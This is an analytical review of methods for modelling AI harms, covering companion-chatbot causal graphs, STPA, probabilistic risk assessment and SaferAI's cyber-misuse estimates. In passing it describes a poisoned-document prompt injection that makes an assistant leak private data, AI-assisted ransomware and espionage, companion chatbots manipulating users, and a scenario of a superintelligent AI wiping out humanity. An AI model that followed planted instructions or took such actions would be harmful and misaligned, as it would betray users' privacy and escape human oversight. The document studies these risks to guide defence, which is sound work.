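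The evidence for the middle of this path comes from users' accounts. The paper reproduces a post by a Replika user who worries about what will happen to the companion if the user can no longer talk to it, and who has avoided it for a day because of the thought. Other users report similar guilt. These accounts show that some people feel responsible for their companions, but not that the missing ending is the cause, and one of the paper's own examples suggests otherwise. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, had an ending, since they died if their owners neglected them, but children were still upset. In later versions, a well-kept pet could find a partner and leave. The kind of ending may therefore matter more than whether there is one.

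Knox and colleagues go too far in describing every cause as a possible point of intervention, because nobody can remove the digital nature of a digital companion. Their graph also lacks the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, so it doesn't show whether any one of the five causes is enough to produce an endless relationship or all five are necessary. If one is enough, a non-profit companion might still have the trait, since there would still be no norm against it. If all five are necessary, removing one would solve the problem. Until somebody finds out which is true, the safest intervention is probably to change the trait itself by designing an ending to the relationship.

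### Judgement, fiction and missing loops

An obvious objection is that the researchers invented the arrows. They included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and they say the list of harms emerged from "a careful yet informal process", so other researchers might have drawn a different graph. Knox and colleagues reply that they are open about this, and that each arrow is a hypothesis for others to test, including with randomised trials. They add that the graph can guide designers even before those tests are done.

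The first part of the reply is convincing, since science needs people to propose hypotheses. The second part calls for more caution. The researchers express their confidence in an arrow only through words such as "might", "could" and "will likely", which are easy to lose when someone brings the graph to a design meeting. A designer could then easily give a guess the same weight as a well-documented effect.

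Some of the hypotheses come from science fiction. The researchers defend this by saying that risks can appear in fiction long before academics discuss them or anyone observes them. One good example they give is a story Ted Chiang published in 2010 about people who raise digital creatures and then see the creatures' virtual world close down. Three years later, Electronic Arts shut down its game Pet Society, and players who still looked after virtual pets there protested. In 2025, some users mourned when OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface.

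Still, many stories never come true, and a reader who remembers only the ones that did will overestimate how well fiction predicts events. Novelists also choose events because they are dramatic. Fiction is a reasonable place to look for possible causal links, but it is not evidence that those links are real. The researchers mostly respect this distinction, since they look for documented cases first and turn to films and novels when they find few.

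The last difficulty is that the graph has no feedback loops. Knox and colleagues explain in a footnote that this is because they chose to give little attention to arrows that run leftwards or within a column. Their example of a leftward arrow runs from a shortage of resources across society to shorter design cycles. In a more troubling loop, lonely people may turn to an AI companion, see less of their friends, become lonelier and use the companion more. Knox and colleagues cite a four-week study in which heavier chatbot users reported more loneliness, and take it as evidence that heavy use can produce loneliness. The same correlation would appear if loneliness produced heavy use, or if each increased the other.

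Leaving out loops makes a graph much easier to read, which may justify omitting them from a first list of hypotheses. A modeller who wants to include feedback can give each variable a date, so that loneliness in January leads to heavy use in February, which leads to more loneliness in March. The graph then has no loops, but it has many more arrows.

Researchers can start from real conversations instead of relying on imagination. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit, and found harmful behaviour by the AI in 10,371 of the excerpts. They sorted this behaviour into six categories, including harassment, encouragement of self-harm and "relational transgression", which includes manipulation and infidelity. They also asked whether the AI had done the harm itself, prompted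 the user to do it, supplied the means, or gone along with something the user had started.

These categories have a firmer basis than the companion graph, even though users chose which moments to post. But a screenshot of a possessive chatbot doesn't show whether its training data, its engagement target or its user's instructions made it possessive. Finding out requires a list of candidate causes, which the left-hand column supplies.

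### Harm without a broken part

STPA, which works back from losses to missing controls, is a more disciplined way to find pathways. Engineers developed it for systems such as aircraft. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies it to a seemingly harmless assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends walking trails. The user describes a walk, the assistant looks up trails through the AllTrails website's data service, and a language model writes the answer.

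Joining entries from different parts of their analysis gives the following chain:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the people with a stake in the system and what each could lose. Walkers, for example, could lose access to accurate information. The analyst then looks for hazards, such as the assistant producing faulty trail information, and turns each one round into a safety constraint: the assistant must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does.
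2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of everything that enforces the constraints, with the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a piece of software, an employee or a regulator. The trail assistant had few, so the team designed some, including a system for monitoring performance. The diagram also includes the data scientists who can change the language model or its instructions.
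3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. One unsafe action is to upgrade the language model without analysing the new version thoroughly.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why anyone would do that. Data scientists might trust the improvements in the new version and forget to check how it works with the trail service.

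The analyst can then write a more specific constraint: nobody may switch to a new model before checking it with the trail service.

*RL-STPA* (2026) explains that a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. This differs from a dangerous capability and from the OECD's use of "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, the hazard could be that the assistant gives walkers wrong information, and a language model that sometimes invents facts is a possible cause.

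Because STPA examines the whole system, it can find harm even when nothing has broken. Another hazard on the team's list is that the assistant recommends trails during hazardous conditions. Suppose the trail service holds accurate data on length and difficulty, and the language model picks the kind of walk the user asked for. The user may still end up on an exposed ridge in a thunderstorm, because no part of the system was designed to check the weather. An STPA analyst would identify this missing control, which an engineer looking only for faulty components would overlook.

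*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) attributes such accidents to unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about more dangerous systems, in which every AI might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. This approach helps with cases that are hard to fit into a taxonomy of technical faults, such as Chicago's gunfire detectors. An analyst using STPA could check whether anything limited how many officers the alerts drew away.

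The method also includes feedback from the start, because the control structure consists of loops in which controllers act, observe the result and act again. For the trail assistant, the team found that its first idea for monitoring was naive, because nobody was required to look at the dashboard and an operator who received too many false alarms might stop paying attention. So the team added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones, and a monthly check on the operator.

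Researchers have extended STPA well beyond broken machinery. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adapts the four steps to psychological harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a second level of constraints, "if-then" rules for what a system must do once it has entered a hazardous state. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) covers three kinds of machine learning, with cases that include a self-adjusting insulin injector and a medical early warning system that uses simple linear regression. Its researchers chose systems whose developers would work closely with them, because the analysis depends on knowing how the developers made their decisions. This is a serious drawback for outsiders, who can compile incidents from newspapers but could rarely draw a company's control structure.

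The other drawback is the amount of work. Hong and colleagues identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for one trail assistant, and admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. To reduce the work, they use a language model, GPT-4o, which could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars and helped them merge the hazards into 50. They insist that developers must still judge which hazards matter.

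Making that judgement is harder than producing the list. The team followed up three hazards: poor personalisation, no system for monitoring performance, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They did not follow up the hazard of recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill somebody. The lack of a monitoring system also looks more like a missing control than a hazard. The exercise supports the claim that developers could anticipate many "unintended consequences" if they tried, but it is less clear whether they would pick out the important ones from more than a thousand candidates.

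### Pathways to catastrophe

For the largest risks, modellers have few or no past cases to learn from. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) drew simple pathways for six of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each model has a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them. Chin usually treats an AI capability as the hazard, because the same capability can do good or harm.

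In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, AI systems first become capable of many kinds of work, and businesses and other organisations then adopt them widely. The systems displace people from their jobs, and those people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Humans lose their autonomy, although no AI has attacked anyone and nobody intended the result.

Comparing this with the flowchart for biological weapons shows why drawing the steps helps. In the weapons case, a malicious person uses a biological design tool to design, produce and release a pathogen. A developer can intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, and public health authorities can intervene late by preparing for a pandemic. In the gradual case, few people want to remove the hazard, because capable AI is useful. Chin therefore puts most of the safeguards later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and in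 ensuring that people's needs are met. The step from losing a job to being unable to afford food depends on whether people have any income apart from wages, which AI developers have little control over.

Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers one scenario among many and includes no probabilities. The models also vary in quality. In the geopolitical conflict model, the entry under "event" is that any event could trigger the conflict. This may be true, but it doesn't help an analyst decide which events to watch for.

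The model of sudden loss of control comes from a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and humanity dies out. Chin concedes that some readers may find the exact path unrealistic, but replies that people who worry about this risk mostly want to prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence, so they care less about what it would do afterwards. That is a reasonable view of the risk, but it weakens the case for the flowchart. If the only useful safeguards come before the AI exists, the later steps add little except vividness. A map of how a company might build such a system without noticing the danger would be more useful.

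### Searching for pathways systematically

A modeller who draws only one scenario per risk will miss many others. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the search for scenarios more systematic by adapting the kind of risk assessment that engineers developed for nuclear reactors. The method begins with a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which has four categories. Three describe where harm can start: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, such as access to the internet. The fourth covers where harm ends up, for example in people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

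Assessors go through the taxonomy and look for hazards connected with each aspect. In what the researchers call bottleneck analysis, an assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, keeps the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. Assessors also consider harms from incompetence, when a system fails at something people want, and from competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. The researchers expect harms from competence to be greater, and point out that ordinary accuracy measures are poor at detecting them.

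An assessor then traces a path from source to harm. In the researchers' worked example, an AI assistant looks up stored documents before it answers. The source is its ability to take in outside documents by itself. This creates a hazard because an attacker could write one containing hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, then later retrieves it during a routine query and follows the instructions. It forwards sensitive data to someone who has no right to see it, and the harm is a loss of privacy.

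The assessor can also work backwards from the leaked data, asking what the leak required. The assistant needed access to the data and a way to send it out. This makes it easier to see that removing the assistant's permission to send data would stop the leak, however cleverly the attacker had written the poisoned document. An assessor working forwards might have thought mainly about how to detect such documents.

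No assessor can trace every path. Fifty aspects make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and each combination could lead to harm in different ways. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that a complete list is impossible, so they use the taxonomy to sample broadly and bottleneck analysis to focus on the aspects most likely to matter. They also prefer a rough analysis of many risks, "a mediocre answer to the right question", to a precise analysis of a few familiar ones.

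This is a good answer to the charge that assessors consider only fashionable risks, but it doesn't tell them when to stop. The researchers say that the criteria for a sufficient sample depend on the aspect, the context and the available information, and they ask assessors to write down their reasons for moving on. Outsiders can then criticise those reasons, but they can't know what share of the serious pathways the assessors found. If the taxonomy lacks an important aspect, assessors who follow every instruction may still not notice the omission.

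The method also depends on personal judgement, especially about how a technical failure would spread through society. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may reach different results. They ask assessors to record the assumptions and evidence behind each step, and they provide a procedure for teams whose estimates of likelihood and severity diverge. Two experts who disagree about a risk can use this record to find the specific step they disagree on, which is difficult if each has given only an overall impression. But the spreadsheet that implements the method was still an early test version when the paper came out, and the paper does not report whether separate teams assessing the same AI system would find the same pathways.

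Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, later called the framework "robust and defensible". In their wider survey, however, they report that traditional risk assessment suits language models poorly, because it assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, and people use these models for almost anything. They also report that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative and that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

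## Putting numbers on a causal pathway

A flowchart can show a regulator where someone might interrupt an attack, but not how many attacks to expect or how much harm a safeguard would prevent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should estimate harm as other industries do. It cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies usually add safeguards when a model does well enough on a test of dangerous skills, but they don't estimate how much harm the model would do with or without those safeguards.

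The researchers, who work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a modeller forecasts that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold and the damage hardly changes, something in the model is probably wrong. A forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

### The formula

For deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, the calculation is:

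Yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

If an attempt requires several steps, its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, as in an event tree.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, or 500 in all. To succeed, a group must break into a company's network, take control of it and encrypt the company's data. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.04, so 20 attempts succeed. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

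If AI doubles the probability of the last step, to 0.4, the harm also doubles, to $40 million. Doubling the number of groups would have the same effect. But AI has more room to raise the probability of the hardest step, because a probability of 0.2 can rise fivefold, while one of 0.5 can only double.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three step estimates is double the true value, the result is eight times too high, and the true harm is $2.5 million. In a chain of ten steps, overestimating each by 20% makes the result about six times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but experts who share an exaggerated view of criminals' abilities will tend to err in the same direction.

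This creates a dilemma about how finely to divide an attack. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and defenders can use a detailed model to see where to intervene. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model will miss some ways an attacker could succeed that an expert might have allowed for if asked a broader question. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, so their combined answers describe an attack nobody would carry out.

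### SaferAI's six steps

The method has six steps:

1. The modellers choose scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a "vector", which means a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cybersecurity produce 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small number that are plausible, mostly resemble past attacks, and give AI a chance to make a difference.
2. They break each scenario into parameters, which are the quantities in the formula. They keep splitting the attack into smaller steps until an expert could estimate each one, and leave out anything an attacker could manage without.
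3. They estimate the baseline, meaning the harm if attackers got no significant help from AI. They use past attacks and industry statistics, and ask a specialist to review the result.
4. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence of risk. So far these have been benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate the uplift, which is the change in each parameter when attackers have an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
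6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each parameter at random from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible harms, with some more likely than others.

Simulation is better than multiplying everyone's best guesses because many ranges are lopsided. An expert might think there are probably 10 criminal groups but could be 60. There can't be fewer than zero, so the average is above 10. In each round of the simulation, the computer also takes all its values from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. The final range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year.

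The team tested the baseline review by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could spot bad estimates, at least when they were as bad as the false ones. His objections are weaker evidence that the other nine were right.

Incident reports could also serve as indicators, but the team considers reports about AI too scarce for this at present.

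### From test scores to probabilities

The fifth step depends on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from specialists. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried it in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025). They asked about one step of an attack on a large company, namely how likely a criminal group is to develop and deploy working malware after tricking its way in. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%.

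The study used five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking contests. Each problem comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, and for the five chosen, these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. They gave a first answer, discussed it and then revised it within 15 minutes.

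The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded answers from two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. On average, the experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that an AI that could solve the hardest problems would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

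The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that came to different conclusions. On the fourth task, which involved escaping security restrictions in the programming language Python, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. Members of the first group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI this capable would help them a lot. Members of the second thought contest problems are neat and isolated, whereas real attacks involve many messy problems at once.

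The discussions widened this gap. The expert with the lowest estimate in the first group raised it from 40% to 55% afterward, while the second group's estimates hardly changed. There were too few people to tell whether that expert heard a good argument or just went along with the others. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

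Still, the exercise showed that the experts disagreed about whether hacking contests for AI resemble real attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore conclude that building more of these contests won't help. They recommend more direct evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Estimates for ransomware

SaferAI and its collaborators then applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail about a ransomware attack on a business with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals exploit a flaw in a public website, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

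For the baseline, the team assumed 10 criminal groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives $102 million a year. Most of the cost per victim is recovery, at $650,000, with a plausible range from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The other $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims, with a range from $50,000 to $400,000. This average assumes that 30% of victims pay, at $550,000 each.

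The data behind these figures is poor. Two firms that track ransomware, Chainalysis and Coveware, put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, but a survey by the security company Sophos found 56%. The team therefore checked whether its figures were realistic overall. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, which is fairly close to the $813 million Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

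Estimating the uplift took much more work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario and revise them after a discussion. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The table compares some of their estimates with the baseline. Each entry gives the most likely value, followed by a plausible range where one is available. In the last two columns, this range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

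| Parameter | Little or no AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50% to 80%) | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Chance of carrying out the final encryption step | 80% (60% to 90%) | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

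The uncertainty in every row is much larger than the effect of AI. For example, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12, but the range runs from 4 to 58. The middle column is out of date, since attackers can now get considerably stronger models.

The human experts' estimates implied more harm than the simulated experts' did. Their probability estimates were close, differing by less than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. When the team combined all the parameters, the increase in harm implied by the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as that implied by the simulated ones. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of uplift, although one expert checked the simulated ones for implausible values.

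Seven of the nine scenarios showed more harm with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools could get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall in estimated harm probably came from the method. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, which raised their average. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even if the most likely value barely changed.

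Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the estimates can help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. However, if simulated experts underestimate quantities and not probabilities, even comparisons will be biased, because AI's effect on the number of attacks will look too small relative to its effect on each attack's chance of success. The finding that no single factor drives the increase in harm across the nine scenarios could therefore change with a different panel.

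Some of the benchmarks are also a poor match for what they are meant to inform. The team linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because its cryptography problems might indicate how well an AI could help encrypt a victim's data. The team admits that payments probably have little to do with either of its benchmarks.

### When one step depends on another

Multiplication gives the wrong answer if the modeller overlooks connections between the steps. Return to the invented example, where the probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose that these are averages over two types of attacker:

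| Attacker | Breaks in | Takes control | Encrypts data | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (half of attempts) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.2205 |
| Unskilled (half of attempts) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1105 |

Multiplying the three averages gives a 4% chance of success, as before, but about 11% of attempts succeed. This raises the expected harm from $20 million to $55 million. Attackers who get through the first step are mostly skilled, so they are much more likely than the average attacker to get through the next two.

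The correct method is to multiply the probabilities of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In this example, these conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.64 and about 0.35. SaferAI's experts therefore estimate each step assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the previous one. This works if nobody can complete a step without having completed all those before it. The experts must also picture the kind of attacker who would have got that far, which is harder than picturing a typical one.

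AI adds another connection because its capabilities tend to improve together, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. A system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. SaferAI's method accounts for some of this, because its experts estimate every parameter for a given level of AI capability.

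But the method leaves out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If AI doubled the chance of success in the original example, and the easier profits attracted twice as many groups, the harm would rise from $20 million to $80 million. A modeller who looked only at the chance of success would expect $40 million.

### Bayesian networks and scenario models

A Bayesian network can represent such connections directly. In the example, the modeller would add a node for the attacker's skill and draw an arrow from it to each of the three steps. Each step has a table listing its probability for every combination of the nodes that point to it. The table for breaking in has two rows, 0.9 for skilled attackers and 0.1 for unskilled ones. Software can calculate from these tables that 11% of attempts succeed.

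An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. Before an attack, there is a 50% chance that the attacker is skilled. If the attacker breaks in, the chance rises to 90%, and the company should take the later steps of the attack more seriously.

SaferAI in fact stores its scenarios as simplified Bayesian networks, with arrows from benchmark scores to the parameters. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a more ambitious use of them, with phishing as their case study. The workshop report compares the two proposals, and its main differences can be set out as follows:

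| | SaferAI's scenario models | The threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One type of attack, step by step | The factors that together determine whether AI-enabled cyber risk crosses a limit |
| Main result | A range for yearly damage | The probability of crossing the limit |
| Defences | A fixed level for each type of target | Nodes of their own in the network |
| Main difficulty | Covering a whole field takes many scenarios | The probability tables can grow exponentially |

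A scenario model is more useful to a company deciding which step of an attack to defend against, while the threshold network is meant for a regulator deciding when to order an audit or pause a model's release. But the threshold network needs many estimates. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs a table with eight rows, and a node with ten needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it is awkward for modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

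People from both projects helped write the workshop report, so it is well informed but not neutral. The report does not apply both methods to the same attack, so nobody knows how far the results would differ.

Many participants doubted that more complicated models would be better. Five parameters have ten possible pairwise connections, and ten parameters have 45. If the modeller has to guess the strength of each connection, the extra guesses may add more error than they remove. A detailed model with poor data can also look more accurate than it is.

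The participants favored building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues argue that the models can be useful even if their estimates of harm differ. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard first. This is sensible as long as the models do not share their main assumptions. If they all rely on the same benchmarks or the same simulated experts, they could easily all rank the wrong safeguard first.

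### What the calculation leaves out

SaferAI's team is open about the method's limits, some of which make the estimates too low. The modellers give no probability to attack methods they haven't included, and they favour scenarios with precedents, so they may miss a new kind of attack that AI makes possible. They also can't add up the scenarios to get an AI system's total risk, because nine detailed scenarios cover only part of what criminals might do. Workshop participants thought that, for similar reasons, many current methods produce only a lower bound on risk.

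Other assumptions could make the estimate for a single scenario too high, even if the nine scenarios together leave out a great deal. In the cyber models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if its safeguards did not work. The models also exclude new defences that companies might adopt in response.

Rare disasters also make the average harm hard to estimate. If 99 attacks out of 100 cost $100,000 and the other costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks might put it close to $100,000. The team's experts estimate a range around the average, and Murray and colleagues concede that this probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately.

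So far the team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. It expects the method to work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, because these risks also involve an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. This reasoning is more convincing for biological weapons than for loss of control, which has no baseline without AI to start from.

The team makes no such claim for bias, or for diffuse harms that build up through many effects over time, such as disruption to the labour market. A company that replaces its staff with AI puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. The people who lose their jobs spend less, which may lead other businesses to cut jobs. It isn't clear what would count as an "attempt" or a success here. The damage from each company's decision also depends on how many others have made the same one, so a modeller can't estimate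 it once and multiply by the number of companies.

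## The case for joining incident data to causal models

Murray and colleagues relied heavily on real and simulated experts because there are few records of attacks that AI made worse. Incident databases hold plenty of records, but their editors often can't tell what caused the harm. Each approach could help repair the other. Modellers can use incidents to find routes to harm they hadn't thought of, or steps they got wrong. A model can help editors decide what to record. For example, anyone who had drawn the Tessa pathway in advance would have asked when the software last changed and whether the person reading the advice was ill. A model can also help readers judge whether three reports in a year are a lot.

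### Where the proposals differ

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues propose using incident data at several points in modelling. Modellers can use past cases to help set a model's starting values, then check its output against recorded losses from earlier years, a test risk analysts call backtesting. Jackson and colleagues also recommend listing each assumption with the evidence for it, and watching incident databases, threat reports and usage logs for signs that an assumption has failed.

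Two cases from the paper on risk thresholds by Jackson and colleagues show why joining incident data to causal models could work. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent, with a good deal of human direction, to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had found an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anyone whose causal model assumed that a human directed every step had to revise it. The number of similar attacks that went unreported hardly matters for this kind of revision.

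Murray and colleagues are more cautious, because they think there is too little data on harm directly linked to AI to validate a model. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. Such an attack would probably make the news, so if an incident database records none, that is evidence that none happened.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would automatically join incident data to causal models for a single deployed system. It would predict how the system will behave, compare the prediction with what the system does, and attribute any discrepancy to the system's data, hardware or model. Operators could also supply records that link a behaviour to a cause, provided evidence supports the link. They support the design with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. Banerjee and Raju concede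 that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible, which is a good reason to include the records.

Other researchers would start with the databases. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to prioritise incident reports with causal links to the use of an AI system. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a standard form, proposed by Agarwal and Nene, with fields for causes, severity, the system and the people affected. Such reports would be much more useful to modellers, though someone would still have to investigate the causes. Hoffmann makes a looser suggestion, that companies start from CSET's six mechanisms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that expert panels interpret incident trends.

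### From 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

The most developed example comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. These included attempts by known hacking groups from over 20 countries to use Google's own model, Gemini. The paper combines this catalogue with records of ordinary breaches and a public list of major cyber events.

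From this material the team chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the exploitation of previously unknown software flaws. It favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. It then divided them into the seven stages of a standard attack chain, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data.

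The team next looked for bottlenecks, which it defined as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. If AI greatly reduces the resources a bottleneck takes, more people can carry out the attack. The team couldn't identify bottlenecks from the 12,000 attempts, because a record of what a hacker asked an AI doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Instead, the team used the security company Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of past breaches and a survey of ten of Google's offensive security experts.

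The survey covered thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Seven of the attacks had two expert assessors, and the other six had one, with a second expert commenting on the result. Weaponisation, the preparation of the malicious tools, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven.

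Some of the averages depend heavily on a single attack. The final stage cost $525,000 on average in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when the 2020 SolarWinds attack is excluded. The experts also based their cost estimates on the work of a well-paid Google employee, and a criminal group might find different stages difficult.

The team then selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11, but this was an early 2025 model, so the score is weak evidence about current models. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) but only about 6% of those in exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to stages such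 as reconnaissance and evasion.

That is a useful correction, and a team that collected only hacking puzzles might not have made it. But the evidence for the pattern is thin. The researchers say the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. The team also wants to know how much time and money AI saves at each bottleneck, but the success rates it reports don't measure that.

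Murray and colleagues measure stages by probability of success rather than cost, which they think applies to more kinds of risk. The choice matters because the two measures can point to different stages. A stage can be expensive but likely to succeed, or cheap but likely to fail.

The team used the incident data to help choose the attacks and to see where hackers were already trying AI, and based the cost estimates on Mandiant's reconstructions and expert judgement. This was sensible, but someone who remembers only that the framework draws on 12,000 cases could easily overestimate how much evidence there is for each step.

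### What three reports mean

Bayesian updating combines a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose a modeller thinks a certain kind of AI failure happens about 10 times a year but is far from sure. She can express this belief as a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate parameter 0.2, which spreads probability over all positive failure rates. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate parameter, or 10. Over the next year, she receives three reports of such failures.

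If the failures happen independently, and each has the same probability *p* of reaching the database, she adds the number of reports to the shape and *p* to the rate:

New mean = (2 + 3) ÷ (0.2 + *p*)

The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Share of events that reach the database | Reports she expected | New mean | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 16.7 | 6.6 to 30.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 10.0 | 3.9 to 18.3 |
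| 50% | 5 | 7.1 | 2.8 to 13.1 |

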